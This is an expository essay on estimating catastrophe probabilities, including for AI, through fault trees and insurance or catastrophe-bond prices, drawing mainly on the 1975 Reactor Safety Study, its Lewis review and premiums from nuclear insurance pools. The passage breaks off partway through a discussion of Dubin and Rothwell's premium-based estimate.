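# Engineering risk models and market prices as estimates of AI catastrophe probability

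## How a fault tree and a price each yield a probability

There are two main ways to estimate the probability of a disaster that has rarely or never happened. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, give each step a probability and combine the results, which they call probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Economists start from the price charged for bearing the risk, usually an insurance premium or a bond yield, and calculate the probability of loss at which whoever bears the risk would break even. Researchers now apply both methods to AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm from an AI system.

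The two methods have given conflicting estimates before, for nuclear power. A US government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt near 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but the premiums insurers charged nuclear plants in those years implied a far higher chance of a serious accident. A small worked estimate of each kind shows how such a gap can arise.

### Fault trees and event trees

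A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back to the basic failures that could cause it. For example, a plant's backup cooling might have two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The top event, "no backup cooling", happens only if both pumps fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate. If each pump fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply to give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

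Now suppose both pumps draw on a single tank, which is empty one time in 2,000. An empty tank stops the cooling even if both pumps work, so it enters the tree through an OR gate. Small probabilities add at an OR gate (strictly, one subtracts the overlap, which is negligible here), so the total rises to 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. The tank contributes five times as much as the pumps. Engineers call a combination of failures a minimal cut set if it is enough to cause the top event and no smaller part of it would be. They usually calculate the total by adding the probabilities of the cut sets.

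Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and identical pumps often do not. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards that the model treated as independent. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, gives the example of check valves that somebody installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. The usual correction uses the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its identical counterparts. If that fraction is 0.1, the shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining independent failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008, so the pumps' contribution is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the estimate that assumed independence.

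The error from assuming independence grows with the number of backups. In a calculation by Stamatelatos and colleagues, three redundant components each fail one time in a thousand, so if their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures share a cause (a beta factor of 0.01), the probability is one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. A fourth identical component would hardly change it. The beta factor matters most to the result, but analysts estimate it from records of similar components failing together, so they have to guess it for a new technology.

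An event tree works in the other direction, from an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. Suppose the main cooling pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years. The fault tree gives the probability that backup cooling then fails, which is 0.0011 + 0.0005 = 0.0016. Multiplying the two gives 0.000016 per reactor-year, or one damaged core in roughly 60,000 reactor-years. Engineers call this the core damage frequency. If the containment building then holds nine times in ten, radiation escapes once in roughly 600,000 reactor-years. People might call either number "the chance of a nuclear accident", although the two differ by a factor of ten.

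The same arithmetic applies to AI in principle. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as the frequency of triggering events, times the probability that the whole sequence follows, times the harm at the end. It is less clear that anyone can fill in the tree. PRA assumes that engineers can name the failure modes in advance. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider that assumption a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended environments and have opaque decision logic.

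Leaving a failure path out of a fault tree can only lower the total probability of the top event, because each path adds zero or more. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) made this objection to the 1975 reactor study, arguing that no team can be sure, even in principle, that it has considered every accident sequence. Some paths are left out deliberately. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts generally omit "errors of commission", in which an operator takes a wrong action instead of failing to act, because nobody can define the full range of wrong actions a person might take.

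A fault tree can still overestimate the probability, because an analyst can assign a pump too high a failure rate or forget a repair that the crew would have made in time. A reviewer can examine and dispute those mistakes because they concern items on the list, but has nothing to check when a path is missing.

### From a premium to a probability

If an insurer charges $100,000 a year for $10 million of cover against some accident, the rate on line is 1%, which is the premium divided by the most the policy can pay. IRMI's *Rate on line*, an insurance reference entry, also uses the inverse, called the payback period. At a rate of 1%, the insurer needs a hundred years of premiums to recover one full loss.

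Not all of the premium is there to pay claims. The loading is the part that goes to expenses, profit, capital and uncertainty. With a loading of 40%, $60,000 a year is left for claims, which is just enough if the policy pays out its $10 million with a probability of 0.6% a year. In general:

premium-implied probability = premium × (1 − loading) ÷ policy limit

The formula treats every loss as a total loss. If a typical claim uses up only half the limit, the same $60,000 covers a 1.2% yearly chance of a claim. A price directly yields an expected loss, and turning that into a probability requires some idea of severity. For example, *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) reports that the modelling firm AIR put investors' chance of losing anything on a 1997 hurricane bond at 0.97% and their chance of losing everything at 0.39%, for an expected loss of 0.63%.

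An insurer who sells at this price has accepted a bet that makes money on average only if the true chance is below 0.6%, so the implied probability is closer to a ceiling on what the seller believes than to the belief itself. The seller may also be wrong. The inference doesn't require the insurer to have ever thought of the figure 0.6%. Wood compares it to judging drivers' views of safety by whether they buckle their seat belts, though no driver has worked out the expected gains and losses.

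### What else sits in a price

The gap between the ceiling and the insurer's belief depends on the loading, which outsiders seldom see in full. They can often find out an insurer's expenses, but they have to make assumptions about the rest. Wood points out that inferring a probability from a nuclear premium assumes that insurers earn no more than normal profits and are indifferent to risk. Neither assumption is safe. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (the firms that insure insurers) what prices they would set. All of them charged extra for the possibility of a large loss (risk aversion) and for not knowing the probability itself (ambiguity aversion).

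Catastrophe bonds make the whole loading measurable because they come with a published estimate of expected loss. Investors put up money, collect interest plus a spread, and forfeit some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. What traders call the multiple is the spread divided by the modelled expected loss. Treating the spread as the expected loss would overstate the modelled figure by this factor. The 1997 hurricane bond covering USAA, an insurer of US military families, had a spread of 5.76% and a multiple of 9.1.

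Multiples change a good deal even when the hazard does not. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) shows that the average multiple on new bonds fell from 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2.29 in the same quarter of 2026. Someone who read probabilities directly from the spreads would have judged the same modelled storm about twice as likely in 2023. Multiples are also higher for unfamiliar risks. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* reports that in the last quarter of 2025, bonds against large cyberattacks and outages were priced at 6.49 times expected loss, against 2.44 for the market as a whole. Part of that gap may reflect the rarity of the losses, since rare risks carry high multiples anyway, but the cyber multiple was also well above that of property bonds with similar expected losses. The cyber multiple is falling as investors get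 used to the risk. For the insurer Beazley, a repeat issuer, it fell from 10.71 in 2024 to 6.84 in the latest deal.

The rarer the event, the more a catastrophe bond's price overstates its probability, because investors require a return on the capital they lock up however unlikely the loss is. Investors in the USAA bond had to lock up $400 million to back a layer of cover whose expected loss was about $2.5 million a year, and would have had to lock up the same sum if the hurricane had been ten times less likely. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, found that spreads on US wind bonds issued between 1998 and 2008 followed a line of 3.33% plus 2.40 times the expected loss. They attribute the constant to the return that investors require on capital at risk and, more tentatively, the multiplier to doubt about the expected loss estimate. On this line, a spread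 read as a probability would be about three times too high at an expected loss of 5%, nearly six times too high at 1%, and about 36 times too high at 0.1%, which is near the lowest expected loss the market trades.

One can solve the fitted line for expected loss to remove the loading from a spread, but for rare events little of the spread remains. A spread of 4% corresponds to an expected loss of about 0.3%, but Bodoff and Gan's 95% interval for the constant runs from 2.38% to 4.27%, so the same spread is compatible with an expected loss anywhere from zero to 0.7%. Below a certain probability, nearly all of the price compensates investors for the use of their capital.

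Market power can also raise the price of cover. In 1996 a subsidiary of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway outbid a planned earthquake bond and sold four years of cover to California's state earthquake fund at 6.3 times the modelled loss. Berkshire's stock market value rose by almost $300 million on the news, which Froot takes as a sign that shareholders thought the contract was priced well above fair value. *On the pricing of intermediated risks* (Froot, 2008), which uses reinsurance data from 1970 to 1994, suggests that market power does not fully explain high prices and that reinsurers' high cost of capital is also important.

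All these multiples compare a price with a model's estimate, and the estimate could be wrong. For near-identical USAA bonds, AIR's expected loss fell from 0.63% in 1997 to 0.44% in 1999, mainly because the firm had revised its model. The insured exposure had, if anything, grown. If hurricane models leave out paths to disaster, as fault trees do, then some of the apparent loading is investors correcting for those omissions, though the Berkshire episode suggests that not all of it is.

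Policy limits counteract the other distortions. A policy capped at $10 million costs the insurer the same whether an accident does $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so its price does not reflect how far damage could exceed the cap. The USAA programme stopped at losses of $1.5 billion, and Froot found that cover for the largest events was also lacking across the reinsurance market. Wood notes that one could read an insurer's refusal to go higher as an infinite price, implying near-certain disaster, or as a sign that the insurer thinks such accidents very unlikely but cannot spread so large a risk.

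### When nothing has happened yet

Where losses are common, an actuarial estimate, which is a probability calculated from the record of past losses, is enough. A record with no losses can still put an upper bound on the probability. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n years without the event, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its yearly probability, because any higher rate would have produced such a record less than one time in twenty.

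By the time of Three Mile Island in 1979, reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years without a catastrophic accident, and people commonly took this to mean that the chance of one was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Wood showed that the chance could be higher, since even at 1 in 300 there was a 19% probability of no catastrophic accident in 500 reactor-years. The 95% upper bound is 3/500, or about 1 in 170. Confirming a figure as low as 1 in 20,000 from the record alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a catastrophic accident.

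The record for AI is too short to be useful. Chatbots came into mass use at the end of 2022, and four years without an AI system killing, say, a million people puts an upper bound of 53% on the yearly chance of such an event (using the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few years). This bound also assumes that the systems of 2022 and 2026 are equally dangerous.

### Yearly rates, cumulative probabilities and extinction

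Premiums and reactor studies give rates per year, whereas people who forecast AI catastrophe often give a single probability for a whole period, such as "by 2100". A constant yearly chance p gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ over T years. The 0.6% from the premium above becomes 17% over thirty years and 45% over a century. Conversely, a 10% chance of catastrophe between now and 2100 is about 0.14% a year. The assumption of a constant rate is tolerable for hurricanes but doubtful for a technology that changes every few months. The probability also depends on the number of units exposed. At a core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a hundred reactors running for thirty years have a 14% chance of at least one melt.

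The size of the harm must be specified just as carefully. Murray and colleagues state their results as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given dollar amount, and an insurer could write a contract in the same terms. At a threshold of $1 billion, a risk model and a premium can refer to the same event, so it makes sense to ask which is more accurate. As the threshold rises, the market no longer has enough money to cover the loss. Artemis counted $65.6 billion in catastrophe bonds outstanding worldwide at the end of June 2026, and a promise to cover a loss of several trillion dollars would be worth only as much as the assets behind it.

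No contract can pay out on human extinction, because nobody would be left to make or settle a claim. Insurance against it would therefore be worthless to a buyer whether the probability was one in a million or one in two. An analyst can still put extinction at the top of a fault tree, but there will never be a premium to compare with the result. Any market evidence would have to come from prices that people set for other reasons while they still expect to be alive, such as the interest they demand on a thirty-year loan.

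## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was meant partly to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 insurance law that limited the damages reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress in August 1972 that it had begun the study.

The AEC was also under pressure over safety. Tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might fail after some pipe breaks. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress, according to *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), a history by the Office of the Inspector General of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. During the controversy that followed the tests, Senator John Pastore asked the AEC for a probabilistic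 estimate of reactor safety.

Before the study, there was no estimate of how likely a large reactor accident was. A 1957 report by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had estimated only how much damage a very large accident might do, because nobody then thought its probability could be calculated. For the new study, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Rasmussen's proposal as a novel combination of fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing stock of operating data. The work took three years, about 70 person-years of effort and $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen Report. A history from the Commission acknowledges that some AEC officials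 had hoped from the start to prove that reactors were safe by comparing them with other hazards.

### How the team built its numbers

Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail, one pressurized-water and one boiling-water, the two designs in commercial use in the United States. Their event trees started from a broken coolant pipe or from a "transient", an upset in normal running that requires the reactor to shut down. They estimated the probability that each safety system would fail using fault trees, which traced failures to pumps, valves, switches and human mistakes.

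Much of what outsiders know about these calculations comes from a panel that the NRC appointed in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall wrote to it with misgivings about the study. The physicist Harold Lewis led the seven-member panel, which included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome. Rasmussen's team therefore discarded the sequences that did not melt the core or that looked too improbable to matter, and added up the relatively few that remained.

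Commercial reactors had not run long enough to supply most of the failure rates, so the team used records from outside the nuclear industry for similar equipment and for human error. Where there were no records, engineers used their judgment. Some of the probability distributions rested on only a few data points, and there was no experience of a reactor's steel pressure vessel rupturing. The team fitted nearly everything to a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale. Lewis and colleagues thought some of the fits were poor but doubted that any was wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

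The probabilities of the sequences added up to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. To estimate the deaths and injuries from a core melt, the team then estimated how the containment might fail, how much radioactivity would escape, where the weather would carry it and how many people lived there. Most core melts in this model caused no early deaths. Wood reports that the most severe accident had a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year and would cause 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 early illnesses and $14 billion of property damage. That accident is 50,000 times less likely than a core melt, so its low estimated probability comes more from the steps after the melt than from the reliability of pumps and valves.

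A short Executive Summary, written for the public, compared these results with everyday dangers. It estimated that, with 100 plants running, an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion. The chance was 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

### A reactor that fails to shut down

In the boiling-water reactor, most of the risk came from transients. After a transient, the control rods should slide into the core and stop the chain reaction, which engineers call a scram. In one sequence that became notorious, enough neighbouring rods stick that the reactor keeps producing more heat than its cooling systems can remove.

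The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. Experience suggested that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion demands (10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹²). The study used this as a lower bound. For an upper bound, it assumed that all three rods failed in 1% of the cases where one did, which gives 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Its final estimate was the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

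Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the logarithmic average. The upper bound was a beta-factor correction for common causes, with a beta of 0.01. The team averaged it on a logarithmic scale with a case that had no common causes, which removed half of the orders of magnitude that the correction had added.

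NRC staff later estimated the probability of scram failure from the operating record instead. During a test at a German reactor, operators had found the scram system inoperable because the plastic coating on its new relays had not cured properly. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 per reactor-year. If plants test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of action when a transient occurs is 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 0.00006. Lewis and colleagues put this at four to five times the study's own figure for the whole system, which implies that the study's figure was about 0.000013. The study's final figure was therefore off by much less than the error in its method might suggest.

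The reactor that the team analysed also had an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core, which cut the calculated probability of a melt after a failed scram by a factor of ten. If there are six significant transients a year, the number the NRC staff used, and a failed scram would always melt the core without this trip, the sequence would occur 6 × 0.000013 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000008 times per reactor-year, or about once in 130,000 reactor-years. The staff's higher scram failure rate would raise this to about 0.000036. That increase alone would raise the study's total for all core melts by more than half.

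Many American reactors did not have the pump trip in 1975. On the same assumptions, their risk from this one sequence would have been about 1 in 2,800 per reactor-year, seven times the study's total. Yet the Reactor Safety Study applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

### Omitted paths and shared causes

Lewis and colleagues accepted that no list of accident sequences could be complete, and asked whether the omissions were large enough to double the total risk. In the three years since the study was published, nobody had found a sequence that did so. Some of the group concluded that missing sequences could at most multiply the risk by a small factor, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that an important sequence would still be found. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that any analysis of such a complex machine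 could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than could be shown from the operating record alone.

The best candidate for an accident path missing from the study is the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, between the study's draft and final versions. Workers accidentally started the fire, which burned through electrical cables. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables apart. Five and a half hours later, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump too small for the job. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

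The team added an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire to the final report and put the chance that it would have melted the core at 1 in 300. For this estimate, they assumed that the last four relief valves could have failed at any moment, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance of failure before then. The valves had actually stopped working because their shared air tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next one. They declined to offer a better estimate than 1 in 300 because few of the events at Browns Ferry had been random in a way that anyone could quantify.

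The study failed to identify fire as an important cause of accidents. The panel was also unconvinced by the team's conclusion that earthquakes contributed little, because the calculation used the same geometric averaging and omitted a factor for the number of pairs of systems that could fail together. The team excluded sabotage, which the panel considered proper because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence.

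Operators posed a different problem because they could make an accident better or worse. The Browns Ferry fire started with a human mistake, and people then saved the reactor by improvising. Both kinds of action were hard to represent in event trees, especially when an operator had only a few minutes in which an action would help. The panel thought the team had probably underestimated operators' ability to rescue a plant, but might also have missed some sequences in which their mistakes had serious consequences. It saw no way to tell which error was larger.

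The team offered 50 comparisons as evidence that fault trees predict well. In each, the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the predicted one. According to the panel, these comparisons involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known record. They provide little evidence of how well the method works for a whole reactor, where shared causes of failure and omitted paths to failure matter most.

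### Error bands and the Union of Concerned Scientists' corrections

The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. Lewis and colleagues were certain that this range was too narrow, though they could not say by how much. The team had not carried all the uncertainties through the calculation. For the control rods, for example, two models gave results that differed by a factor of a million, and taking the geometric mean hid that difference.

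The width of the range also affects the size of the best estimate. The team reported medians, which are the values that the true rate is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. An insurer's expected claims depend on the mean, which is higher because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

If a factor of five bounds a 90% range, σ is ln 5 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.98, and the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,000. If the correct factor is 30, σ is about 2.07 and the mean is 8.5 times the median, or about 1 in 2,400. Someone who accepts the team's median but thinks its error band is too narrow could therefore expect several times as many accidents as the headline figure implies.

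The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, published the best-known set of corrections in 1977. By Wood's account they raised the expected damage about sixtyfold, and the group meant them to show how large the errors might be, not to replace the study. The corrections covered more than the core-melt rate, because at any given probability the group expected 10 to 100 times as much damage. Part of the dispute over damage concerned later cancer cases. Lewis and colleagues found that respectable estimates ran up to five times the study's figures, and certainly no more than ten times.

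Industry reviewers, by contrast, thought the study's estimate was too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written by the contractor Science Applications, drew on earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at most four times too low. It agreed with the panel that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13.

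The Union also accused the team of dishonesty. Internal memos showed that the team had discussed how to treat quality control, the checks that a plant is built as designed. One option was to collect only evidence that the checks worked. The memos' writer recommended an honest audit instead, but the final report left out the section on quality control. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge, though they said that even considering the first option deserved "strong disapprobation". Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of their report. Whatever the motive, the omission matters because a fault tree usually describes the plant as designed, and at Browns Ferry the cables were not where the drawings required.

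### What the Lewis review concluded

The panel reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study's poor treatment of common-cause failures and doubts about its completeness suggested an underestimate. But the probability could also have been too high, because the team gave operators little credit and often chose cautious values out of regulatory habit. The team also raised the estimated risk by adding 10% of the probability of each category of radioactive release to the neighbouring categories, which the panel called "plain wrong".

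The panel nevertheless judged fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. It had more confidence in the study's ranking of accident sequences than in its absolute probabilities. An analyst who uses the same doubtful assumption throughout may still correctly identify the weakest part of a plant. The study team did so at least once, when it found that a problem with check valves was the largest contributor to core melt in the pressurized-water reactor it studied. Plant owners had fixed the problem by the time the panel reported.

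It criticized the presentation most harshly. The report was so hard to follow that other engineers could seldom retrace a calculation. One company that reviewed the draft counted 45 deficiencies, of which 34 remained in the final version. The Executive Summary compared deaths soon after a reactor accident with deaths from other causes and left later cancers out of the charts. Reviewers had asked the team to label the figures "early fatalities", but the team had not done so.

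The NRC accepted the findings. In a January 1979 policy statement, it withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It did not reject the rest of the study, and it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. In an internal survey, the NRC found only three cases in which staff needed to reconsider work that had relied on the study's results. It also found that most NRC letters on the subject had quoted those results without properly explaining their uncertainty.

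### After Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident supported the study in one respect, because it followed the kind of sequence that Rasmussen's team had warned about. The team had named small leaks, transients and human error as leading contributors to risk, at a time when regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules still did not reflect this finding. Both official inquiries into the accident called for more use of the study's method.

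The method then became standard. Analysts completed at least 18 more plant studies between 1975 and 1983, and in 1988 the NRC asked every owner to search its plant for weaknesses, preferably with a PRA. The NRC later extended the search to fires and earthquakes, which Rasmussen's team had treated as minor.

The official estimates changed less than one might expect from the controversy. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, a 1984 review of the plant studies found that the estimated rate of severe core damage was usually on the order of once in 10,000 reactor-years, about twice the 1975 rate. The uncertainty was about a factor of 10 for faults inside the plant and 10 to 30 for fires, floods and earthquakes. In 1990 an updated study of five plants, two of which Rasmussen's team had also analysed, estimated the chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

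These figures fall on either side of the original 1 in 20,000, but they only weakly confirm it. The later analysts had better data and examined plants that owners had modified after Three Mile Island, so they were estimating a different risk. They also used the same basic method, so all the studies would omit any accident path that no analyst had thought of.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, advised the NRC not to use PRA's numerical estimates as the sole or primary basis for its decisions, and to treat them as a supplement to traditional engineering analysis. The auditors found that more research would narrow some of the uncertainties, but that others might be inherent in the method. The NRC agreed. The auditors' evidence in PRA's favour was mostly about faults it had uncovered, which are useful to find whatever the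 true probability of a core melt. At one plant, for example, an analysis showed that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, and the owner quickly corrected the fault.

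## Accident probabilities inferred from nuclear insurance premiums

Insurers were selling cover against reactor accidents in the 1950s, long before anyone had calculated how likely one was. With almost no record of losses, they set premiums by judgment. Economists and consultants have since inferred accident probabilities from those premiums. Their best-known estimates range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, compared with the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 for a core melt, though each estimate refers to a different kind of accident.

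### Nuclear pools and the Price-Anderson Act

Electric utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI. Insurers were wary because an early accident could cost them a large sum before they had collected enough in premiums to pay for it. They therefore formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in which each company took a small share of the risk from every reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, and ANI is the only pool selling nuclear liability insurance.

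In 1957, private insurers together would offer only $60 million of nuclear accident cover. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. The government covered the next $500 million at low rates, and the Act capped a reactor owner's liability at the total of $560 million. *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Heyes, 2002) explains that lawmakers meant this as temporary help for an "infant industry" and expected it to last ten years. Congress has since extended the Act to 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

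The private premium covered only claims by the public, up to a limit. Owners insured the reactor itself separately. Originally, the government would have paid claims above the private limit. Reactor owners would now share that expense, each owing up to about $158 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) records no accident that has caused public damage above the private limit.

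### Denenberg's layers

In November 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. He took the insurance pool's premiums for a typical reactor, assumed that 42% went to expenses, and treated the remaining 58% as expected claims. Wood later applied the method to every layer of the $95 million of coverage then on sale.

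| Layer of cover | Premium per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | $9,425 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | $3,770 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | $1,885 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,724 |

(Wood's text gives the chance for the top layer as 0.0058, but $580 divided by $1 million is 0.00058.)

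Each figure is the chance that damage reaches that layer, so it includes all worse accidents. The pool pays for the thirtieth million only if damage reaches that layer, and then it usually pays in full. Dividing the cover into such thin layers avoids having to guess how much of the limit a typical accident would use.

The top layer's implied probability of 1 in 1,700 is about twelve times the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt probability. This comparison understates the disagreement, because most core melts in the study did little damage outside the plant. For an accident causing about $25 million of public damage, Wood puts the study's estimate at 1 in 33,000 and the insurers' at 1 in 1,060, which is 31 times higher.

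The 1 in 1,700 is the least informative figure in the table, though it is the one people usually quote. The pool's general manager had said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. With that minimum price and a loading of 42%, the method cannot produce a probability below 1 in 1,700, whatever the insurers believe. Insurers who fully accepted the study's 1 in 20,000 would have expected claims of at most $50 a year on each million of top-layer cover, but would still have charged $1,000.

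The lower layers cost more than the minimum, so their prices could have varied with the risk. But each doubling of cover from $5 million to $40 million adds exactly $32,500 to the premium, which looks more like a rule of thumb than separate judgments about accidents. If the pool had continued the pattern, the next $40 million would have cost about $810 per million, implying a chance of roughly 1 in 2,100. The minimum therefore raised the price only slightly at that level, but it would have raised the price of any higher layer much more.

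### Four policies after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island left its owner with a cleanup bill of around $1 billion, and the owner had $300 million of property insurance. The NRC then hired consultants to study whether utilities could insure one another against the cost of dismantling a wrecked reactor. Pricing this insurance required the probability of an accident that permanently closes a reactor and leaves it more contaminated than ordinary retirement would. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) inferred that probability from the premiums for four existing policies.

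Their formula extends the simple one for a premium-implied probability:

probability = premium × (1 − loading) × F ÷ (S × A)

Here S is the insurer's cost for a large accident and F is the share of all claims that comes from large accidents. A adjusts for anything else that changes what the premium is worth to the insurer, such as interest or refunds. For ANI's liability policy, the average premium was $380,000, the loading was 30% and F was 99%. The policy limit was $160 million, but the consultants assumed that large accidents would cost anywhere from $25 million to the limit, with an average of $73 million to $92.5 million depending on how common the smaller ones were. Before the adjustment for A, these figures give a chance of a large accident between 1 in 353 and 1 in 277.

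| Policy | Cost of a large accident | Yearly premium | Implied chance after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI, public liability | $73–93 million | $0.27–0.75 million | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| ANI, damage to the plant | $300 million | $1.0–1.75 million | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
| Nuclear Mutual Limited, damage to the plant | $375 million | $1.38 million | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, replacement power | $156 million | $1.51 million | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

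The last two insurers belonged to the utilities, and their premiums are compatible with almost any belief about how likely accidents were. Nuclear Mutual, for example, returned the unused part of each year's premium but could charge its members up to fourteen extra annual premiums after a large loss. Chernick and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the two ANI policies. They concluded that the pool's rates reflected an accident probability of about 1 in 400, within a range of roughly 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

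This figure differs from a core damage frequency because a reactor can suffer core damage that its owner repairs, and the ANI property policy also covered fires and explosions that do not damage the core. Chernick and colleagues treated the events that exhaust these policies as only "roughly comparable" to the accidents they wanted to price.

Unlike Denenberg, they also chose not to use the price of the top layer. Reactor owners had to buy all the liability cover on offer, so the pool had no particular reason to divide the total premium correctly among the layers. The same objection applies to every row of Wood's table. The 1973 premiums for all layers total $250,000 for $95 million of cover. With Denenberg's loading, this implies an accident probability of 1 in 655 if every accident uses up the full limit and 1 in 330 if the average accident uses half, so much of the difference between 1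 in 1,700 and 1 in 400 comes from the method.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the 1981 study as a sign that insurers estimated the risk accurately before an accident occurred. But the study used premiums from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, and took several other inputs from that accident. For example, the 75% used for F in the property policies was Three Mile Island's share of all the pool's property losses. The consultants counted 416 reactor-years of operation for large American light-water reactors, with one accident of the relevant kind. An insurer could have arrived at 1 in 400 from that record alone.

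The 1973 schedule is better evidence of what insurers thought before the pool paid for the worst accident in its history, and prices rose surprisingly little afterwards. Extending that schedule to $160 million of coverage at $1,000 per million would have produced a premium of $315,000. The 1981 average, soon after the payout, was $380,000, only about a fifth higher. Either the insurers had already allowed for such an accident, or their prices had never depended much on its probability.

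### Dubin and Rothwell's 0.9%

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from a footnote. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, started from an average liability premium of $800,000 and allowed 60% for administration. They took from ANI's premium schedule an expected loss of $35 million per serious accident:

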